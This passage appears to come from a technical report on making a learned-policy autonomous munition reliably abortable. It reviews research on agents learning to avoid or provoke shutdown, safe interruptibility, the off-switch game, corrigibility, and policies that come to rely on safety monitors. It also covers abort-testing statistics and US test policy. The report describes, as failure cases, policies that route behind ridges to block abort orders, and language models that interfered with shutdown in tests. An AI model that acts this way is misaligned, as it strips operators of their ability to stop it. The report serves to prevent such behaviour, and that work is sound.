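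Suppose the designers of the imagined munition reward only hits, and simulated operators order an abort in one attack out of ten. Over open ground, every order gets through, and the munition hits in 95% of the runs that are not aborted, or 85.5% of all runs. Behind a ridge, it hits in only 90% of the runs that are not aborted, but the ridge blocks nine abort orders out of ten, so it hits in 89.1% of all runs. Training therefore selects the less accurate route. A faster dive could also score better, because it leaves less time for an abort.

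Changing the sign of the reward reverses the preference. Designers often give a reward of −1 per step to make a policy finish quickly. The total is then −100 without stops, about −50 with a 1% chance of a stop at each step, and close to zero if the operator stops the policy immediately, so training favours provoking a stop. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an earlier model of this kind, in which the reward is zero in the shutdown state and negative everywhere else, so the best policy is to shut down at once. A munition trained this way might learn to fly towards the boundary where its monitor ends the flight.

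### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. Working outside then earns 0.5 on average, ignoring the trip out, so the robot learns to stay indoors. The person only wanted to keep the robot dry, but the shutdowns changed the task it was learning.

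Their solution is to treat a stop as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. In state *s*, the agent takes action *a* with this probability:

*θ · I(s) · π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θ · I(s)) · π(a|s)*

Here *π* is the policy the agent is learning, and *π_INT* is the policy that a stop imposes, such as halting all movement. *I(s)* is 1 if the designers' rules call for a stop in state *s* and 0 if they don't, though it can take values in between. The number *θ* is the probability that the agent obeys. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite stops during training, *π* becomes the best policy for a world in which nobody will stop the agent again. Such an agent has no reason to avoid or seek stops.

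Whether an agent meets this definition depends on how it learns. Q-learning keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each state. After every step, it updates the table using the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action, even if the agent takes a different one. Sarsa is similar but uses the value of the next action the agent actually takes.

Suppose that continuing an attack is worth 10 and turning back is worth 2, and that an operator forces the munition to turn back half the time. Ignoring the discount, Q-learning assigns a value of 10 to reaching that point, and Sarsa assigns 6. If another route without stops is worth 8, only the Sarsa agent learns to take it. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by changing its update to use an action drawn from the agent's own policy in place of any action forced by a stop.

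The proof assumes a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. A camera-guided munition can't meet the last condition, because there are more possible images than any simulator could show it even once. The agent must also ignore some stops during training, because always obeying could keep it from exploring. Ignoring stops is acceptable in a simulator but not in live flight. Under one suitable schedule, the agent obeys with probability 1 − 1/√*n* after *n* visits to a state, which means 90% of stops after 100 visits and 99% after 10,000.

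A more practical limit is that many current policies learn by policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of filling in a table of values. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods could easily be made safely interruptible, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists them as not safely interruptible without modification. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) reports that when researchers trained two agents in a small grid that tests safe interruptibility, Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, allowed shutdown, while A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to resist it.

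Safe interruptibility trains a policy to act as if nobody will ever stop it, so the training doesn't reward saving fuel for the return flight after a recall. A separate rule has to reserve that fuel.

### The off-switch game

Safe interruptibility keeps an agent from learning anything from a stop. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead treats the stop as useful information. In the game, a robot aims to do what is best for a human, but it is considering an action whose value to the human, *U*, it doesn't know exactly. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and let the human decide.

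If the human always allows good actions and stops bad ones, the robot never loses by asking. If the human makes mistakes, and the action looks worthwhile on average, the robot should ask only when correct stops prevent at least as much harm as mistaken stops lose in value. This condition is *E[−U(1 − π(U))] ≥ 0*, where *π(U)* is the probability that the human allows an action of value *U*.

Suppose a correct attack is worth 10 and a wrong one −30, and the operator errs equally often on correct and wrong attacks. The table shows how the result changes with the munition's estimate of its own error rate.

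| Estimated chance that the attack is wrong | Value of attacking at once | Value of asking a perfect operator | Highest operator error rate at which asking still pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 8 | 43% |
| 5% | 8 | 9.5 | 14% |
| 1% | 9.6 | 9.9 | 3% |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A machine that is certain it is right defers only to an operator who never makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deferring is sometimes wrong. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But in a weapon, misplaced certainty is a serious problem. A network that labels a bus as a truck with 99.9% confidence would calculate almost no benefit from asking the operator, just when the operator needs to step in.

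Later versions of the game reach similar conclusions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human is only partly rational, the robot will leave the switch working only if it is uncertain. But *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a very uncertain robot would defer so often that it would be of little use. A munition that asked its operator about every vehicle would also need a communications link, which jamming may have cut.

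A deeper objection is that the robot may be wrong about how to learn what people value. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a machine whose designers tell it to maximise people's internal satisfaction. The machine could be unsure which drug works best for this and still resist attempts to stop it from drugging people. Thornley and colleagues similarly object that the robot must already have the goal of serving its user, which is much of what designers don't know how to ensure.

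The game is therefore a poor basis for a weapon's abort. It is more useful as a warning against letting a model's own confidence determine whether it consults the operator.

### Corrigibility and later proposals

Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. A corrigible system tolerates or helps with attempts to change it or turn it off, and doesn't deceive its programmers. It also tends to repair a broken shutdown button, or at least report that it is broken, and stays correctable as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

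The simplest model gives an agent one score for normal operation and another for shutting down after someone presses a button. Suppose normal operation scores 100 and there is a 10% chance of a press. If shutting down scores 20, the agent's average score is 92, so it gains by blocking the button even if doing so loses it 5 points. If shutting down scores 150, it gains by getting someone to press the button, even if that loses it 5 points. Shutting down must also score 100 for the agent to gain nothing from either action.

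"Utility indifference" keeps the two scores equal by adding a correction whenever someone presses the button. The agent will then shut down on request, and won't give up any of its score merely to change the chance of a press. But Soares and colleagues found two failures. In one, an agent that writes software for construction machines won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make those machines obey the button, because the correction makes up for any score it loses if they disobey. A planner that assigns targets to munitions could likewise fail to make them obey.

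The other failure involves a coin toss worth 10 for heads and nothing for tails, so watching the toss without interfering has an expected value of 5. If the agent builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the only tosses without a press are heads, and the correction gives a press the same value as those tosses. The agent therefore scores the plan at 10, although the chance of heads has not changed.

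These arguments concern agents that can plan ways around their controls. Soares and colleagues note that making simple agents shut down is straightforward. A network that only moves fins is a simple agent, though its training reward may have produced habits that interfere with stopping it. The problem is more relevant to a planner built on a language model, and some language models have interfered with shutdown in tests.

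One approach is to make shutdown the policy's goal. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) defends this, partly because a system that escaped human control would then turn itself off instead of doing harm. Soares and colleagues had objected that such a system might manipulate people into stopping it. Goldstein considers this objection less serious than it sounds, but a weapon with this goal could threaten the wrong target to make its operators order an abort.

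Elliott Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference about how long they run before shutdown, but to prefer better results among runs of the same length. Training repeats the same task several times and reduces the reward for run lengths the agent has already chosen often. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so its best strategy is to choose the length at random and then do as well as it can in the time available.

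The training method multiplies the reward for each run by *λ* to the power *a − (i − 1)/k*, where *a* is the number of times the agent has already chosen a run of that length, *i* is the number of the current attempt, and *k* is the number of lengths available. If *λ* is 0.9 and there are two lengths, an agent that chose the long run in its first two attempts gets 0.9 times the normal reward for choosing it again, and 1.11 times the normal reward for switching to the short one.

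Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested this on agents that collect coins in grids of up to five squares by five, where pressing a button delays shutdown. In 200 test grids built from designs the agents had not seen in training, agents trained with two policy-gradient methods collected 11% and 18% more of the coins available for their chosen run length than ordinary agents. They scored 0.75 and 0.77 for how randomly they chose between run lengths, where an even split between two lengths scores 1 and a 79–21 split scores about 0.75. According to *Towards shutdownable agents*, a summary of the work, two language models trained the same way became about half as likely to influence their own shutdown in an unfamiliar test. Qwen's average probability of doing so fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23.

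Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this indifference can reduce how much an agent achieves. If a short run yields one coin and a long run yields 100, an agent that chooses each equally often collects about 50 on average, while an ordinary agent collects 100. Thorstad also argues that the theorems behind the proposal don't show that a catastrophe is hard to stop, because an agent that cares about people's wishes would treat a request to shut down as a reason to shut down.

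In response to the worry about random choices, Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent in the real world rarely knows how long each option will last. They argue that a trained agent would therefore pursue its goals normally but never sacrifice anything to change its chance of being shut down. This would remove the munition's reason to accept a lower hit rate behind the ridge. But an experiment with coins in a small grid is weak evidence about a weapon, and 0.30 is still far too high for anything that carries a warhead.

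### Whether policies come to depend on a monitor

If a monitor corrects every dangerous action during training in the simulator, the policy may never learn to avoid those actions itself. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 agents to find out how often this happens (*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, 2022).

The agents had three simulated tasks. One was to keep a pendulum upright, and the others were to dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions without exceeding a speed limit that tightened as it approached. The researchers compared five ways of training:

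| Training | What the agent experienced |
|---|---|
| No monitor | Ordinary rewards only |
| No monitor, with a penalty | Lost reward when it broke a safety limit |
| Monitor | The monitor corrected unsafe actions at no cost to the agent |
| Monitor, with a penalty | Lost reward whenever the monitor intervened |
| Monitor, with corrected records | Learned from the monitor's action as if it had been its own |

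They repeated each variant with ten random starting points, used two learning algorithms, and tested every finished agent 100 times with the monitor on and again with it off. Their answer to whether agents become dependent was "sometimes", and it partly came down to the random starting point. These are the average success rates for one algorithm, PPO, with a monitor that simulates its backup controller before deciding whether to intervene:

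| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with the monitor on | Success with it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

The agent with the best score in two dimensions lost most of its ability when the monitor was off. A buyer who tested it only with the monitor on would have chosen it over the agent trained with a penalty. The penalty reduced dependence on the monitor but did not eliminate it.

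Training on corrected records, which include actions the agent did not choose, worked worst with PPO. On the pendulum task, PPO agents trained this way lasted all 200 steps with the monitor but only about 65 without it.

Agents can also succeed often while behaving unsafely. In a two-dimensional docking task, PPO agents were trained with a different monitor, which checks a safe region that engineers define in advance. After the monitor was switched off, agents trained without a penalty docked 83% of the time but broke safety limits about 155 times per run, compared with about once for agents trained with one. Agents trained with neither a monitor nor a penalty broke the limits about 132 times, so the missing penalty probably mattered more than the monitor. Hamilton and colleagues likewise concluded that a good reward is generally more important than keeping the agent safe during training.

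Other researchers favour training with the monitor. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) found that doing so speeds up learning and improves the final performance of the policy and monitor together. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a monitor need not lower the performance a policy can eventually reach. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), removing both the monitor and its penalty made results worse on a pendulum, a cart balancing a pole and a simulated quadrotor. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same monitor in training and in service, so that policies learn to avoid needless overrides.

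Most of this disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. The later ones mainly measured how well a policy works together with its monitor, while Hamilton and colleagues also measured how the policy behaves without it. For a weapon, behavior without the monitor matters because the monitor can fail. Suppose the monitor fails on one flight in 1,000 and, independently, the policy heads across a boundary on one flight in 100. The munition then crosses the boundary once in 100,000 flights. If the policy has come to rely on the monitor to turn it back on every flight, the munition crosses once in 1,000 flights.

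### Choices for training a weapon

The simplest way to keep stops from affecting the reward is to leave them out of training and add the stop path afterwards. If the simulator needs stops, for example to practise recall, the training program can credit a stopped run with the estimated value of carrying on. In the first example, a credit of 100 makes the stop irrelevant. But the estimate has to be accurate. A credit of 80 lowers the total to about 90, so training again rewards avoiding stops, while a credit of 120 raises it to about 110, so training rewards provoking them.

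Deleting the stopped runs from the training data makes attacks look safer than they are. Suppose a bus appears in 40 of 100 practice attacks near a village, the operator stops all 40, and the other 60 succeed. Without the stopped runs, the record contains 60 successes in 60 attacks, and the policy learns that attacking near villages is safe. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias. Switching off learning when a run is stopped doesn't solve the problem either. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that the run still ends with less total reward. The simulator has data on which vehicles are buses, so training should penalise choosing one as a target whether or not anyone stops the attack.

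Designers can also withhold information that helps a policy predict stops. A policy that receives the radio's signal strength can learn where abort commands fail to arrive, so that reading should go to the autopilot and the loss-of-link timer rather than to the policy. The policy can still infer poor reception from terrain, so simulated stops should arrive at random times and work equally well on every route, even where a real radio would fail. The policy then can't make stops rarer by choosing a route where terrain blocks the signal.

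Random stops still encourage the policy to hurry if they reduce its reward. With a discount of 0.99, a hit 100 steps away is worth 37% of its full value, but a 1% chance of a stop at each step reduces that to 13%. Training may then favour a quick dive, which gives the operator less time to stop it. Random stops therefore work best when combined with the credit for stopped runs.

If training includes a monitor, the policy should receive a penalty for each intervention, and the army should test it with the monitor both on and off. The army should run the tests without the monitor in a simulator and count broken limits as well as hits. A second policy trained without any stops would be a useful comparison. If the first policy spends much more time behind hills or dives much faster than the second, it has probably learned to avoid aborts.

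### Policies that no longer learn in service

An army will usually freeze a munition's weights before use, so the munition can't learn anything from an abort in combat. Its designers therefore don't need to solve the hardest part of safe interruptibility, which arises when an agent keeps learning while people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong set out to solve that problem, but they note that if designers train an agent to the best policy first and add interruptions afterwards, the agent is already safely interruptible.

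Freezing also preserves any bad behavior the policy learned in training. If it learned to prefer the ridge, every copy will prefer the ridge, however many times it is aborted. The results on reward and on dependence therefore apply fully to frozen weapons. The off-switch game and the work on corrigibility apply mainly to planners, because a frozen language model can still make new plans from its inputs during a mission.

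The policy can also slowly learn to avoid aborts through updates, even if no munition learns in flight. If engineers retrain it each month on recordings of real flights, aborted attacks enter the training data. The engineers should mark every stop in the recordings and apply the same rules to it as to a simulated stop.

Munitions that learn together need one more precaution, because stopping one changes what the others experience. If a munition keeps missing its target whenever an operator stops the one ahead, it may learn to stay away from munitions that operators often stop. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2017) shows that the conditions that ensure safe interruptibility when agents learn about their joint actions are not enough when each agent learns independently. If the agents can detect interruptions,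 however, removing the affected observations restores safe interruptibility. A training program for a swarm should therefore record when operators stop each munition and share that record with every other munition's learning process.

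## Testing whether the abort works

An army needs evidence that the finished weapon will stop, no matter how carefully engineers train the policy and keep it out of the stop path. The amount of evidence depends on the reliability the army wants to claim, and flight trials alone rarely provide enough.

### How many trials a reliability figure takes

Suppose testers want to show by trial alone that an abort works at least 999 times in 1,000, with 95% confidence, as test ranges require. An abort with reliability *R* has a chance of *R* to the power *n* of succeeding in all of *n* independent trials. Testers can claim a reliability of at least *R* once that chance falls to 5%, because a less reliable system would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests. They therefore need ln(0.05) ÷ ln(*R*) trials without a failure.

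| Trials without a failure | Reliability shown at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.905 |
| 300 | 0.990 |
| 2,995 | 0.999 |
| 29,956 | 0.9999 |

If the test plan allows one failure, the number of trials needed to show 0.999 reliability rises from 2,995 to about 4,740. A system that fails once in 10,000 orders, ten times better than required, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials and so not passing the test that allows no failures.

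The total number of trials can also hide thin evidence for one phase of flight. If 2,900 of the trials take place in level flight and 95 in the dive, a record with no failures supports a reliability of only 0.969 in the dive, where a failure matters most. If each trial destroys a munition with a hypothetical price of $50,000, the full set costs about $150 million.

### Why analysis works better for a valve than for a policy

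Ranges avoid these numbers by testing components, checking the assembled system before flight and calculating the whole system's reliability. The Range Commanders Council separates acceptance tests, which look for manufacturing faults in equipment that will fly, from qualification tests, which check the design by putting sample units through harsher conditions.

Builders also have to show that the system has spare signal strength and battery charge. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight safety system analysis* (2011), an older rule for commercial rockets, requires a radio signal about four times as strong as the receiver needs, even with the transmitter at its lowest power and the antenna badly aimed. Each battery must hold at least 150% of the charge the flight will use, plus enough for checks and delays on the ground. The builder must also identify any function that nobody can test,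 and any single cause that could disable both a component and its backup.

Redundancy further reduces the number of trials needed. Suppose 300 trials without a failure show that a type of receiver works 99% of the time, and either of two such receivers can stop the vehicle. If they fail independently, both fail once in 10,000 orders. But if a tenth of each receiver's failures have a cause that disables both, both fail about once in 925 orders, which just misses the 0.999 requirement. The FAA's *Guide to Reusable Launch and Reentry Vehicle Reliability Analysis* (2005) calls failures with a shared cause common-cause failures.

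A few harsh tests of a receiver or a valve cover many milder conditions because engineers understand the physics. A receiver that works with a weak signal will normally work with a stronger one, and a valve that closes at −40 °C and at 60 °C will normally close at 20 °C. Harsh tests don't give the same assurance about a learned policy, which may pull out of a dive correctly in fog but fail to do so in sunshine.

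The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that learned components may have no physical model that consistently predicts their output, so testers have to examine the whole system. Weather, terrain, traffic and enemy actions could easily combine into billions or trillions of conditions.

The main obstacle is that testers cannot randomly sample the conditions a weapon will meet in a future war, not that there are so many combinations. If they could, a random sample of 2,995 conditions would support the same statistical conclusion whether there were a million combinations or a trillion. This is another reason to keep the stop path separate from the model, because testers can then use the older methods on the stop path, which is the part that has to work.

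### A thousand drones with the same fault

An army that orders 1,000 drones to stop probably wants all of them to stop. If each has an independent 0.999 probability of stopping, the chance that all do is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%, and on average one drone fails to stop. For a 99% chance that all of them stop, each drone needs a reliability of 0.99999, and showing that by trial would take about 300,000 aborts without a failure.

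Resending the abort order helps if the first message was lost, but not if the drone's receiver is broken. An army should therefore expect a few drones to keep attacking, and give each one a timer that ends its attack even if it receives no order.

In each row of the table, an average of one drone in 1,000 fails to abort. Shared causes of failure are still more dangerous, because one software fault can disable the abort in every drone at once.

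| Cause of the failures | Chance that all 1,000 stop | Chance that none stops |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 37% | Practically zero |
| A tenth shared by the whole fleet | 41% | 1 in 10,000 |
| All shared by the whole fleet | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 |

The fleet in the bottom row has the highest chance of a perfect result and also the highest chance of a disaster. A buyer who specifies only average reliability cannot tell these fleets apart.

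Testing more drones does little to reveal a shared fault. Suppose the software rejects every abort after its message counter runs out, 1 hour 49 minutes into the flight. A thousand drones could all pass a one-hour test and then fail on a six-hour mission. That test amounts to 1,000 trials of the relays and batteries, but closer to one trial of the shared software. To find shared faults, testers need to vary the conditions, including the length of the flight, the date, the keys and the order of events.

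Shared faults can also cause false stops, as when more than a dozen of the US Navy's drone boats idled during the same exercise. An army can limit both kinds of failure by installing each update on part of the fleet first. It could also use two independently designed receivers, each in half the drones, so that a fault in one design affects at most 500 drones. It would then have to test and maintain both designs.

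### Five tests of an abort

Testers should start with the cheapest test, so that they find wiring faults on a bench rather than in flight. On live flights, the munition also carries the range's own termination system. If the safety officer has to use that system because the munition did not respond to an abort command, the flight counts as a missed termination, even if nobody was hurt.

| Test | What counts as a failure | How it shows in the data |
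|---|---|---|
| Command path alone | A valid order has no physical effect in time, or an invalid order has one | Times recorded at the operator's button, receiver, relay and fuze contain a long gap or a missing entry |
| Every operating state | The munition stops too late, does something unsafe for that state, or resumes its attack | Stopping times are longer in one state, or the log returns to "attack" without a new go order |
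| Jamming, spoofing and damage | The fallback starts late or not at all, or the munition accepts a forged order | The time from the last valid message to the fallback exceeds the timer, or the reported position drifts away from the range's radar track |
| Misbehaving policy | The policy's output affects whether or when the munition stops | The policy's commands still reach the fins after the abort, or stopping times differ from those with the policy switched off |
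| Repeat after each model update | The new version fails where the old one passed, or stops with less time to spare | Results differ when both versions run the same scenarios |

The first test can be done on a bench, without an aircraft. A machine that sends one abort order every ten seconds can finish 2,995 trials in about 8 hours 20 minutes. Testers should spread the trials over perhaps 30 receivers, because repeated trials of one receiver cannot reveal a bad batch among the others. Parts that work only once, such as a burnt-out link in the fuze, need a separate set of samples. Testers can also measure false stops on the bench. If the receivers run for a combined 3,000 hours without one, testers can say with 95% confidence that a six-hour flight has at most about a 0.6% chance of a false stop.

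For the second test, the munition might have ten operating states, including launch, search, dive, return and waiting on the ground. Running 300 trials without a failure in each state shows a reliability of 0.990 for that state, and doing this for all ten takes about the same effort as showing 0.999 overall. Testers should also send orders just as the software changes state, when one part may have stopped checking for an abort and the next may not have started. During the dive, they can send the order progressively later to find the last moment at which it works, then compare this with the calculated 1.1 seconds before impact.

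In the third test, testers increase the jammer's power in steps and check what the munition does once it loses the link. A blocked order is not in itself a failure. They also send a false satellite signal that shifts the munition's apparent position gradually, since a sudden jump is easy to detect. Then they disconnect an antenna, drain a battery or freeze the computer that runs the model, introducing these faults one at a time and then in pairs. The Department of Defense recommends similar "failure path testing", which covers network failures, crashes and exhausted memory, and checks that the system recovers or fails safely.

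For the fourth test, testers can replace the real policy with a program written to cause as much trouble as possible, because waiting for the real policy to misbehave could take years. The program might hold the fins hard over, flood the data lines, use all the available computing time and report a false position. If the munition still stops as quickly as it does with no policy running, testers have good evidence that a separate stop path will work with any trained model. If the learned policy has to fly the munition home, they can't test a recall this way and have to test the real policy in as many conditions as they can.

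The fifth test catches changes that engineers didn't intend. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) notes that training runs on the same data may produce different models. It also asks testers to consider the effects of compressing a model to fit its hardware, so they should test the version that will fly. Some test data must stay hidden from the developers, who could otherwise train the model to pass. If engineers update the model monthly and repeat 2,995 trials each time, they need almost 36,000 trials a year, most of them in a simulator. If the weapon has a separate stop path, they can usually leave out the bench trials.

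### Searching for rare failures

Random simulation is a slow way to find a rare failure. If an abort fails in one flight out of 10,000, testers need almost 30,000 random runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. They can find it faster by choosing difficult conditions to simulate.

Suppose the abort fails only when a steep dive, a strong tailwind and a frozen speed sensor coincide. If testers make this combination 1,000 times as common, so that it appears in one run out of ten, 29 runs give a 95% chance of finding the failure. To estimate the real failure rate, they count each such failure as one-thousandth of a failure. This method, called importance sampling, works only if they know how common the combination is in real flights.

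Testers usually don't know in advance which combination of conditions is dangerous. A search program can look for it by scoring each flight by how much time was left when the munition stopped. It might run 1,000 random flights, keep the 50 with the least time left, change their conditions slightly and repeat. A flight that stops with 0.2 seconds to spare passes, but it might fail in a slightly stronger wind.

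The Department of Defense's guidebook describes two related methods. Automatic domain randomization varies features such as lighting, weather and sensor noise to create many unusual scenarios. Boundary testing looks for places where a small change in conditions causes a large change in behaviour. The guidebook names software for boundary testing but doesn't give figures for how many failures either method finds, so a buyer should first try both on a policy with faults that engineers planted.

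Both methods depend on the simulator. If it doesn't model ice building up on a fin, no search will find a failure that ice causes. Testers should repeat the worst simulated cases in real flights, and treat a search that finds no failures as weaker evidence than the same number of random trials.

### What US test guidance covers

US weapons go through developmental testing, which helps engineers find and fix problems, and operational testing, which shows whether ordinary troops can use the weapon in realistic conditions. The autonomy guidebook is advisory and applies to developmental testing. A companion, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers AI-enabled systems in general.

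Manual 5000.101 sets binding requirements for operational testing. Survivability tests must include attempts to corrupt the training data and to feed the model misleading inputs. Testers must also support ways to disengage a fielded system that performs badly, or to return it to an earlier version or safer mode. The manual sets no reliability figure for disengaging, so the buyer has to choose one.

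A larger gap is that the manual, as issued in December 2024, does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It therefore covers a network that learned to recognise trucks from labelled photographs, but not a flight policy trained by trial and error or a planner built on a language model. The Department of Defense plans to add reinforcement learning and generative AI when test procedures mature. Directive 3000.09 still requires tests of weapons that use these methods, including after changes, but the manual gives testers no detailed procedures for them.

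### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees these tests. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals over malfunctioning weapons, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and end its contractor support. He argued in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that redundant work at the office was slowing the delivery of weapons, and he expected to save more than $300 million a year.

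The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the effects. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorised civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) puts the starting figure at 126. The number of weapon programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or been cancelled. Even so, by GAO's figures, the number of programmes per civilian position rose from about three to nearly four.

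Staff told GAO that they had more programmes than before, or programmes outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. They also had trouble getting test data for about two months. Military Times notes that GAO identified this as a risk and did not identify a case in which a fielded weapon had an undetected fault. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025), former officials said the staff cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety.

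Independent testing matters a great deal for an abort. A range's safety staff check that they can end a test flight, but it isn't their job to check whether a soldier can stop the same munition over a town. The services still run their own tests, but they also want to field the weapon. The reorganisation eliminated the directorate that handled emerging technologies. Its head had helped sponsor the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (2023), a study of testing for AI and autonomous systems.

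As of February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a faster acquisition route known as the middle tier. Staff feared that the services could use this route to avoid some tests. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, writes that the office also removed all its public reports from its website, so outsiders can see less than before.

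### Fielding first and learning in use

Hegseth argued for speed in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." A weapon that spends two more years in testing protects nobody during that time, and the enemy may have new jammers by the time the tests end. Combat also produces conditions that no simulator includes. In its guidebook, the Department of Defense gives the example of an autonomous system that has sometimes behaved in unintended ways and has not been tested in some expected conditions, but could save lives in an imminent operation.

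This argument is weaker for aborts than for target recognition or navigation, which a munition uses on every flight. Suppose an army flies 1,000 munitions a month and orders an abort on 5% of them. It would collect 50 trials a month and need five years to reach 2,995, and engineers may update the model many times in those five years. If the army fielded the munition after only 300 clean trials, it could have about six missed terminations a year without contradicting its test results.

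The army may not learn much from those failures either. A munition that fails to abort usually destroys itself and its recordings, so investigators can't tell whether it never received the order or received it and didn't carry it out. The receiver should therefore send back confirmation of each order and each step taken to carry it out. In its guidebook, the Department of Defense also warns against fixing safety failures only after they occur, and against a "fail fast" culture that produces fragile systems.

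Earlier testing can save time. In December 2025, GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers from the start, test in short, repeated cycles and keep asking users for their views. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, but by August 2026 it had not addressed any of them, according to the letter from Senator Warren's office.

An army can also finish testing the stop path before fielding the weapon, then update the learned policy quickly with the stop path as a safeguard, as the X-62A team did with its safety trips. It can also approve the munition for one task at a time, beginning over open sea, where a failed termination is less likely to hurt bystanders. Approval for roads near towns should wait until the abort has worked without failure in trials in that terrain, with the jamming and traffic the munition would meet there.

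## Reviewing a system against DoD Directive 3000.09

An autonomous weapon programme must satisfy Directive 3000.09, as well as produce good test results, before the weapon can enter US service. The latest public version of the directive is from 2023. It is Pentagon policy, not law, so the department can rewrite it or waive parts of it without asking Congress.

DoD Directive 3000.09 has no section on aborts. To find out whether people can stop a weapon, a reviewer has to piece together the answer from clauses about time limits, controls, AI and software changes.

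### The clauses on stopping

Exemptions from the directive include mines, unarmed vehicles and munitions that an operator guides by hand, for instance over a wire. A drone that a soldier flies into its target over an optical fibre is therefore probably exempt, but the directive covers it if software controls the last part of the flight. Systems that are not weapons are also exempt, which may include a planner that assigns targets to munitions. CSIS argues that software that selects targets and decides when to strike should be treated as a weapon system in its own right. If it were, a review would have to cover the planner's abort as well as the munition's.

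The directive's most useful clause covers limits on engagements. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time, area and other constraints its commander and operator intend, it must either "terminate the engagement" or obtain further input from the operator. "Terminate" has a broader meaning here than on a test range, because a munition that breaks off and circles has also ended its engagement. If the link is down, the munition can't obtain input, so it has to break off.

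Suppose the imagined munition is allowed to attack only during a ten-minute window, and it starts its 12.5-second dive five seconds before the window closes. It would hit the target 7.5 seconds after the window closes. A reviewer should check that the munition can't start a dive in the last 12.5 seconds of the window, and that the learned policy can't change the clock.

Like any limit set in advance, this clause doesn't stop an attack that becomes wrong while it is still within bounds.

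Operators must also have clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions. The display must show the system's status and distinguish what the operator must do from what the system will do. A Patriot officer needed that distinction in 2003, when ordering launchers to ready caused a missile to fire. But the directive doesn't require deactivation to work in flight, so a switch that crews can reach only on the ground might satisfy the wording.

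The directive repeats a set of ethical principles for AI from 2020. The "governable" principle requires the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This clause comes closest to requiring an abort for every weapon with a learned policy. A contractor could still argue that a munition diving at the truck its operator chose is behaving as intended, even if there is a bus beside the truck. The buyer can prevent that argument by defining an abort in the contract as stopping any attack the operator no longer wants.

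The directive requires software changes made after the first operational tests to go through appropriate checks to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". It doesn't list those features, so the programme should name the abort as one of them in writing. The checks must also identify new operating states. For example, if an update lets the munition wait above a road for a target to return, testers should find out whether an abort works during the wait.

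Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon's autonomy algorithms on new data. Quick reprogramming helps correct mistakes, but each new version may break something that worked. A stop path outside the model makes it easier to meet both requirements.

### What the directive leaves open

The directive gives no figure for how reliably a weapon must abort. It assigns oversight of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability to the under secretary for research and engineering, and requires only that tests and training provide "sufficient confidence". Its definition of failure does not require a programme to achieve "the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets", but without a figure, one reviewer could accept an abort function that another would reject. If an army orders 50 aborts in a campaign, on average a 90% reliable function fails five times, while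 a 99.9% reliable one fails once in every 20 such campaigns.

Three other things are missing. The table gives the nearest wording for each gap and what a buyer could add.

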